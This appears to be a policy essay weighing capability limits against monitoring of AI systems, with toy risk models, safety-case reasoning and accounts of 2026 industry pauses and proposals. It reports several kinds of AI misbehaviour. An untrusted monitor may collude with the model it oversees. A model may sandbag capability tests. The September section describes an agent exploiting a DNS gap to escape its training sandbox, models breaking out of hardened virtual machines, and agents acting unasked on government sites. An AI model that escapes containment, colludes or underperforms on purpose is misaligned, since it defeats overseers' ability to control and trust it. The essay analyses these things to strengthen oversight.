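Competition also weakens monitoring, because a rival can ignore good monitoring practice as easily as it can ignore a limit. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that companies have an economic incentive to oversee their systems less, and that people scrutinise AI less as they come to trust it.

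Governments can partly avoid choosing between the two strategies. *The Closing Window* argues that a state can slow, steer or stop AI development only if it can monitor AI training within its borders. Money spent tracking chips therefore serves both strategies.

### Adaptation, information and help from AI

A monitor can detect a kind of harm that nobody foresaw, but stopping it may still require planning ahead. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that an emergency kill switch works only if somebody has specified what should trigger it, and that reversing an agent's actions requires a safe state to return to. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back medical records that its agent has emailed to a stranger. UK AISI found that experts disagree about whether developers can prevent harm by watching agents' actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones.

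Monitoring also shows the company what its agent tries to do. A limit alone doesn't, but the company can easily log the attempts it blocks. If the company removes the agent's permission to delete databases and records every refused attempt, it learns how often the agent tries without losing any data. The value of this information is therefore a reason to log what the agent does, but not to leave it unrestricted.

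The premise that AI will improve monitoring matters most for the future and is the least certain. Narayanan and Kapoor are hopeful, arguing that advances in AI help people detect deception as well as helping models deceive, and that defenders have an advantage because they can examine a model's internal workings.

Carlsmith is more cautious because the helper may not be trustworthy. He distinguishes trusted labour, from people or from models too weak to scheme, from untrusted labour, such as another copy of the model being supervised. An untrusted helper might collude with the model it oversees and approve that model's harmful actions. A developer can test for this by giving the helper deliberately bad outputs and checking that it reports them. But Carlsmith considers this "extremely dicey" with a superintelligence, which might find ways to collude that people could neither foresee nor notice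 without further superhuman help.

Dependence on AI can also develop gradually. According to *Lessons from External Review*, if AI systems help write the monitors and logging software that will later oversee AI, oversight stops being an independent safeguard and becomes something a system could attack. Copies of the same model may also share a blind spot, so a company that has ten copies check one another may get much less than ten independent opinions.

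Better oversight can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. If a developer finds a reliable way to check work that people can't judge unaided, it can use the same method to train a model on more of that work. The model then becomes more capable, perhaps beyond what anyone can monitor. Spending on oversight may therefore speed up capability gains, depending on how the developer uses the results.

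### A toy model of the choice

An invented example shows how these considerations trade off. The numbers are only illustrative and don't describe any real system.

Suppose a company can run a limited system that produces work worth 100 or an unlimited one that produces work worth 150. Each makes 10 harmful attempts, and each attempt that gets past the monitor costs 20. If *V* is the value of the work, *m* is the miss rate and *S* is any extra spending on monitoring, the company's net gain is

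*V* − 10 × 20 × *m* − *S*

| System and miss rate | Value of work | Harm from misses | Extra spending | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, 5% | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Unlimited, 5% | 150 | 10 | 0 | 140 |
| Unlimited, 40% | 150 | 80 | 0 | 70 |
| Unlimited, improved from 40% to 20% | 150 | 40 | 20 | 90 |

When the monitor works equally well on both systems, the limit only reduces useful work, so monitoring without it is much better. But a more capable system is usually harder to monitor. If the monitor misses 40% of the unlimited system's harmful attempts, the limited system nets 20 more. If it misses 30%, both systems net 90.

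Spending 20 to halve the 40% miss rate is worthwhile because it saves 40, but it only brings the unlimited system level with the limited one. Halving the rate again, to 10%, saves 20, and halving it to 5% saves another 10. If each halving costs 20, the company should pay for one and stop. The claim that the next dollar should go to oversight can therefore be right for a company with a poor monitor but stop being right once the monitor improves.

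A more capable system may also do more damage with each successful attempt. If each missed attempt by the unlimited system does 40 units of damage, the break-even miss rate falls from 30% to 15%.

The company can do better by limiting only part of what the system can do. Suppose half of the unlimited system's harmful attempts rely on one permission, and removing it would lose work worth 10. With the original 40% miss rate, the remaining five attempts would cost 40, so the company would net 100, more than with either the fully limited system or the improved monitor. Removing the permission would still be the best of these options as long as the lost work was worth less than 20.

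In practice, the company wouldn't know its miss rate this precisely. If it planted 100 harmful actions and the monitor missed 30, the true rate could be from about 21% to 40%. The company would need a much larger test to tell which system was the better choice.

### When one miss ends everything

The model so far assumes that the company can absorb each loss and carry on. But some harms would be unrecoverable even if they happened only once, such as an agent releasing a dangerous pathogen or copying itself beyond anyone's reach.

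If a monitor misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Even with a 1% miss rate, the chance is nearly 10%. To keep the chance below 1%, the monitor can miss no more than about one attempt in a thousand. An agent that waited for a gap in the monitoring would have a higher chance of getting through.

A limit helps only if it makes the system too weak to cause a catastrophe with a single attempt that the monitor misses. Otherwise the risk is still 40%. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 10,000 and the limited system can't cause one, so it still nets 90. The unlimited system can match that only if its total chance of causing a catastrophe is about 0.6%, which requires the monitor to miss no more than roughly one attempt in 1,700. To demonstrate that its monitor was this good, the company would have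 to plant about 5,000 harmful actions and see it catch every one.

The case for monitoring is stronger if the company doesn't allow ten attempts. If it shuts the system down permanently the first time the monitor catches a harmful attempt, a catastrophe happens only if the monitor misses the very first one, so the risk falls from 40% to 5%. With a limit but no log, the company wouldn't know that the system had attempted anything harmful.

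But a 5% chance of losing 10,000 is still an average loss of 500, more than three times the value of the unlimited system's work. Shutting down at the first real alarm is also difficult when most alarms are false. The company would have to investigate each alarm quickly, and its managers would have to give up a profitable system because of a single attempt that did no damage.

### Systems weak enough to contain

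Anyone who intends to build a superintelligence can't rely only on limiting its abilities, because it would by definition be vastly better than people at every mental task. Carlsmith thinks such limits might still help somewhat, since a superintelligence that was somewhat worse at hacking would have more trouble getting past defences run by weaker AI systems.

Oversight doesn't have the same definition problem, although the monitor would probably have to be superhuman too. Carlsmith therefore looks for a "sweet spot" where AI systems can't disempower humanity, given the precautions in place, but can still help people enormously with safety and other problems.

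Systems of roughly human ability might be in this range. They could do research on alignment and oversight far faster than the few people now working on it, and people might still be able to recognise any harmful plan the systems came up with. The developer could then use this research to supervise somewhat more capable systems and repeat the process. Limits on the first systems make it possible for people to oversee them, and this oversight makes their research safer to use.

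The weak point is that AI systems don't have the same mix of abilities as people. A system could be worse than people at most tasks but good enough at another to devise a plan that nobody recognises. A developer would have to measure particular abilities as well as average performance, but a system might deliberately do badly on the tests. Removing particular abilities could help, although planning and persuasion are among the hardest to remove.

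Carlsmith thinks containment can be useful even if it is imperfect. If escape is less likely to succeed, cooperation becomes more attractive to a system weighing the two. But he thinks that by the time developers build a full superintelligence, they will probably also need a mature science of shaping what AI systems want.

### What the time is worth

Restraint can also give oversight time to improve. In an essay on restraint, Carlsmith's basic argument is that safety research takes time, even if AI does most of it, and that developers who don't have enough time before each new generation of systems may lose control of those systems.

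A delay also postpones the benefits of safe AI. Carlsmith discusses an argument by Bostrom that focuses on people alive today. If superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, every year of delay means that some of them die before it arrives. Bostrom therefore concludes that a delay of a few years may be justified, but probably not one of a decade or more. In this argument, whether a delay is justified depends on how quickly the risk falls during it, even if the risk starts very high.

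Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations. He puts the average person's annual risk of death at about 0.75%, and the annual risk of a non-AI existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of delay would need to reduce the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile, depending on whose interests count for more. He thinks this would be quite easy for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

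If safety research reduces the risk by two percentage points a year, a three-year delay allows a reduction of six points. If nobody does the research, the same delay has drawbacks and almost no benefit. The research, in turn, may be finished too late to use if there is no delay. Restraint and oversight research therefore make each other more valuable, and anyone who funds only one should expect less from it.

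Nobody knows how long a delay could last. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, so a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a faster, sixfold annual gain, which would shorten this to about 15 months. Progress would probably be slower during a pause. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for research.

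Even supporters of a ban don't expect it to last forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No". Yudkowsky and Soares expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods or that somebody would get around the ban. They would use the time to make people more intelligent so that those people could work on alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of this to take more than a decade, and he thinks a pause is unlikely to hold that long.

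He also worries that an international body strong enough to stop AI development might concentrate power dangerously, and that democracies that slowed down might lose ground to authoritarian rivals. He still supports serious work on restraint, but disagrees with those who want the field to abandon technical safety research in favor of it. That position seems reasonable, particularly because a delay is of little use without the research.

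### Combining several layers

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should combine data filtering, changes to a model's weights and guardrails, because each fails in a different way. To use invented figures, if each layer stopped 80% of attempts to obtain dangerous help and the layers failed independently, only 0.8% of attempts would get through all three. Somebody who downloaded the model and removed the guardrails would face only two layers, so 4% of their attempts would succeed, and retraining the model could raise that much further. A combination that works well for one developer may therefore work badly for another that lets people download its model.

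Siddiqui and colleagues prioritise filtering for models with published weights. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can rely more on guardrails, which are also the best defence when a model works out something dangerous from harmless facts. The researchers expect several moderate safeguards to harm performance less than relying on one stage of training for all the protection, though they don't test this.

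For agents with access to sensitive tools, such as a bank account, they favour fixed rules outside the model. A fixed rule can sometimes guarantee that a forbidden action won't happen, while a monitor can only make misuse unlikely. A method called information-flow control combines fixed rules with monitoring. The system labels each piece of information by how far the company trusts it, then tracks which pieces influenced the agent's decision. For example, the agent can't make a payment if a web page of unknown origin influenced the decision. This is much less restrictive than banning all payments, but the labels have to be right, and tracking the influence of each piece can take more computation than producing the answer.

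Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend limits, although they oppose restricting AI development. They want agents to have access only to the resources they need, and they want automatic circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They disagree with supporters of restraint mainly about how capable models should be allowed to become.

The best use of additional money also depends on what companies already fund. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, told Reed in an interview that he expects OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to deal with misaligned superintelligence through a mixture of training a model's character, methods for supervising work that people can't easily check, and "a lot of monitoring". He didn't include limits on ability. If he is right, the leading companies already spend heavily on monitoring, and spending more on it may help less than the argument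 for oversight assumes.

There is no agreed formula for dividing effort between limits and monitoring. Fist and Khan want the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to publish guidelines on dividing resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. Such guidelines could settle how much a company spends on safety overall, but the company would still have to divide that money between limits and monitoring.

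The company with the software agent could first separate the harms it can undo from those it can't. It should use fixed limits for actions such as deleting the last backup or sending customer records outside the company, because catching these afterwards is little help. It can rely more on monitoring for ordinary code changes, which engineers can reverse. The first few limits will probably block little legitimate work, since the agent rarely needs those permissions. Each additional limit will block more, and at some point the company will prevent more harm by improving its monitor than by adding another limit.

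## Making further capability conditional on working monitoring

A developer can also make limits depend on monitoring. Under a conditional limit, developers accept a ceiling on capability and go past it only after showing that stated safeguards work. If the safeguard is monitoring, a developer whose monitor has fallen behind has to improve it before building a more capable system.

The company with the software agent could do this on a small scale. Suppose the agent works only on copies of customers' databases, and the company wants to let it work on the live ones. It could keep the limit until its monitor catches all of 300 planted harmful actions and can suspend the agent within a second of an alarm. If the company removed the limit before testing the monitor, it might not discover that the monitor was bad until customers' data had been lost, but it would gain nothing from a good monitor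 if it never removed the limit.

### What the rule has to specify

The people who write such a rule have to choose a measure of capability and the first score at which developers must stop. They also have to decide what monitoring must achieve before developers can continue, what evidence would show this, who judges the evidence, and what happens to a developer who breaks the rule by going past the limit.

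The monitoring milestone can be an invention or a level of performance. Pachocki's example, quoted by Davidmanheim, is developing a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought. A company could claim to have met that milestone by announcing a new kind of monitor, even if it caught less than the old kind. A level of performance, such as missing fewer than 1% of attempts to steal a model's weights, is harder to claim this way, but it covers only the kinds of attempt that evaluators think to stage.

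The rule about evidence must also account for repeated tests. A monitor that misses 1% of harmful actions has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 planted ones. If the company tries ten such monitors, each on a fresh set of 300, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck. The judge therefore needs to see the failed tests as well as the successful one.

A capability ceiling that was raised because monitoring worked may later need to be lowered. The newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones, and Pachocki expects the main current methods of checking alignment to degrade further. The company with the software agent can withdraw a permission in minutes, but lowering the ceiling for a whole field could mean withdrawing models that millions of people already use. Governments and companies would therefore probably find it much easier to freeze the ceiling than to lower it.

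### Conditional rules inside the laboratories

Some companies already make their own progress conditional on safeguards. The 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the model's risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

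In August 2026, OpenAI had to consider whether Astra, a model it was developing, met the Critical threshold. It said it "cannot rule out" critical cybersecurity abilities in the model and slowed work on it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the company's response, which included securing its research systems and expanding its monitoring of chains of thought. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and began to rewrite the framework.

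This was a conditional limit in practice, but a loose one. The word "sufficiently" leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the company can change the framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also provides for a response when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI responded by loosening its own requirements, one careless developer could lower the standard for others.

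Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A waiting period gives people time to look for problems, but it isn't a conditional limit if it ends on schedule regardless of what they find.

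### The November and December proposals

In September, Pachocki said that laboratories might need to slow down as AI automated more research and monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). His November 22 essay asked for an industry standard with a first limit on development, a metric people could track across companies, and a concrete achievement developers would need before going further. He hoped this would lead to a series of limits.

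He also wanted developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the range where he expects new abilities, and on how to look for flaws in the safety cases for those models. They would have to do this by the time anyone first used the models, even inside the company, because a model can cause trouble long before customers get it.

On November 30, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman made the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. The post gives human control as the reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under its proposal, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

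Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as the shared measure and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), their post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

| Part of the rule | OpenAI's proposals in November 2026 |
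|---|---|
| Measure | Perplexity; Pachocki adds "other measurements" |
| First limit | No number, though Pachocki expects new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 |
| Monitoring milestone | People can still monitor models; one example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors |
| Evidence | A demonstration of sufficient safeguards, with no agreed standard |
| Judge | Not specified |
| Penalty | Not specified |

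In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls the post a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". The criticism is fair to the post as written, since a developer could not break a limit that has no number. It is less fair to the general idea, because a limit that can rise is still real if some possible test result would stop it from rising. The proposals could meet that standard once somebody filled in the missing parts.

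Kaplan replied on December 4 with a somewhat different aim. His main concern is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable versions of themselves, could happen without human oversight, so the measures he prefers to pretraining loss alone include an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. If a model let a company do a year's research in a month but people could follow everything it did, it might meet OpenAI's condition on monitoring and still be a cause for concern by Kaplan's estimate.

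His proposal to test whether a model can evade monitoring also ties the measure more closely to the milestone. Pachocki's rule compares a model's loss with progress in monitoring, so someone has to decide how much monitoring each level of loss requires. Testing a particular model against a particular monitor shows directly whether the model has become too capable for that monitor.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

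OpenAI stopped and restarted its own work before proposing that others do the same. On September 20, an AI agent was searching for information in a training sandbox. It used its search tool and tried without success to reach search engines directly. It then found that the sandbox did not adequately filter DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used this gap to reach a public chatbot outside the sandbox.

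北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on OpenAI's disclosure, says that monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. But the system that should have automatically ended the run failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alarm. In that time, the company's software agent would take more than 100,000 actions.

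OpenAI announced on September 25 that it had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its latest models. ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on continued as normal. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. One had found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which nobody had asked it to do.

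This was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The company had improved the security of its tests after the attack on Hugging Face in July, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the changes were not enough. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

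The checks focused on containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training and evaluation to offline environments and using the company's strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers used to confine programs. They also found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI blocked the original gap at two independent layers.

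Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, counted from the day of the escape, which was five days before the announcement. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had also resumed internal use of its most advanced systems. OpenAI's detailed account of the new containment is dated October 23, three weeks after training restarted, so outsiders could not use it to judge the decision beforehand.

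Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The visible losses were the 11 days and the run in which the agent escaped, which OpenAI decided not to restart. Training had already penalised escapes of this kind, so the company planned a new run with more work on alignment.

OpenAI therefore showed that a leading developer can stop its most important work at short notice, which sceptics of a pause might have doubted. But the company decided when to stop, what to check and when to continue, and the main new safeguard was a tighter limit on what its models could reach. The incident also shows why a milestone for monitoring alone is too narrow. The monitor detected the escape quickly, but the model kept running because the shutdown failed. A better milestone would also require OpenAI to show that it can stop a model.

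### How a safety case would argue for going further

While training was paused, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

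*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a developer who wants to go beyond a limit, the objective might be to keep the annual chance of a catastrophe below an agreed figure. The developer would argue that the system meets this objective and use test results as evidence. The scope is the set of conditions under which the conclusion applies, such as use by the developer's own staff with a particular monitor running. If the developer released the model to the public, it would need a new case.

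*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes inability and control among its categories of argument. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Evaluators test whether the system has the necessary abilities, and try hard to draw them out in case it is holding back. A control argument is that the system may be able to do great harm, but safeguards would stop it.

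A conditional limit marks roughly the point where a developer can no longer argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous and must argue instead that it can be controlled. Below that point, the developer needs less from the monitor because it can rely on the model's inability. OpenAI reached this point while developing Astra, when it could not rule out a critical ability and had to rely on its safeguards.

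A control argument must cover everything between an attempt and the moment someone stops it. If *a* is the chance that the system makes a serious attempt, *m* the chance that the monitor misses it, and *r* the chance that the response fails after an alarm, the risk is

*a* × (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*)

If the monitor misses 5% of attempts and the response fails to stop 10% of those it catches, 14.5% of attempts succeed. Halving the miss rate reduces this to about 12%, while halving the failure rate of the response reduces it to just under 10%. Even a perfect monitor would leave 10%. Arguing that *a*, the probability of an attempt, is tiny because the model is well aligned would be a different kind of argument, and tests of alignment are less reliable when models suspect they are being tested. A cautious judge would ask whether the case still holds when *a* is 1.

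In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why safety case methods from older industries don't transfer easily to AI. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, and its parts respond to the same inputs in the same way. AI developers discover much of what a model can do after training it, and its behaviour can change with a new prompt or further training. A safety case for AI therefore needs constant updating.

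This is especially hard for a limit on training, because the developer needs permission before the more capable model exists, so the evidence has to come from weaker models. One partial solution is to raise the limit in small steps, so that the next model resembles one that evaluators have already tested, and to repeat the tests at intervals during training. Small steps make a sudden change less likely but don't rule it out, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what abilities will appear next.

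### If nobody can produce the evidence

If Stein-Perlman is right that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, developers will either stay below the first limit for a very long time or go past it without good evidence.

Supporters can reply that staying below the ceiling is right when nobody can show that exceeding it is safe. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Davidmanheim goes further and thinks the right starting point is to stop all training until people agree on rules. A developer also needs less evidence to take one small step under close supervision than to remove the ceiling entirely.

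Companies may weaken a milestone they can't meet. Each month below the capability ceiling costs them money, and the people who wrote the milestone may be pressured to conclude that an existing monitor satisfies it. Writing a numerical test in advance makes this easier for outsiders to notice. A company could still change the test, but it would have to do so in public.

### Research during a pause

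Developers waiting at a conditional limit could still accumulate better algorithms, then use them all at once when the limit lifts. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests restricting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

It is hard to define that spending so that companies can't simply rename it. The easiest definition would count all of a company's work, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can use the remaining computing power for safety and partly so that outsiders still get access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. They also ignore activities that use little computing power, which keeps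 the rule manageable but would miss a clever idea that needed few experiments.

Such a rule, combined with a conditional limit, could improve companies' incentives. Researchers would have plenty of computing power for building and testing monitors, and success would let the company develop more capable models. However, a developer may have to build a stronger model before testing a monitor against it, and a judge would have to decide whether building that model counted as safety work.

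### Companies as their own judges

OpenAI's leaders make the final decision under its framework, as they did in September. That is a serious weakness in a rule meant to hold back the company's own products, because the people who decide whether the evidence is good enough would also lose out from a delay.

Kaplan's answer is to use outside evaluators. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators who would verify its safety practices and report incidents, so they could notice repeated tests or a monitor that someone had switched off. But to judge a conditional limit, they would also need the power to refuse permission, and protection from being dismissed by Anthropic for using it.

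Lee and colleagues describe a more independent arrangement, in which a government body or an accredited outside organisation checks each safety case for completeness and consistency. A shared registry would keep the approved versions so that overseers could compare systems and trace changes. This would make it harder for a company to reuse an old argument for a new model unnoticed. The reviewers would still need enough expertise to challenge a company that knows far more about its model than they do.

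A penalty probably requires a government. The US federal government seems unlikely to impose one soon, since President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". States can sue. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing. Such a lawsuit can make carelessness expensive, but it comes after the event, whereas a conditional limit is supposed to stop a developer beforehand.

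### Agreements between competitors

Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. But competitors who agree to hold back better products may break antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among the leading AI companies not to train stronger models could look like an agreement to restrict supply.

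A good motive may not be enough to defend a joint pause by AI companies under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose rules stopped members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they justified a pause by citing the dangers of a race.

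The legal suspicion is also reasonable, because the companies negotiating a limit would know where each of them stood and could choose a number or a test that mainly held back a particular rival. They could also make the required safety case too expensive for newcomers.

Companies can reduce the legal risk by agreeing on less, such as a common method of measuring loss or testing monitors. Each company then remains free to decide what to build, and courts tend to be more tolerant of technical standards than of agreements not to compete. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that each laboratory could adopt individually, which is legally safer than a joint promise. However, a court might infer an agreement if several companies adopted the same limit after discussing it, and a limit that any company can abandon alone gives the others little reassurance.

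A law imposing the limit on everyone would largely avoid the problem, and American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by laboratories and for government measures that change incentives and help with monitoring and coordination. Legislation would also settle who the judge is and what the penalty is, but it may take longer than the few months in which OpenAI's models might reach the range that worries Pachocki.
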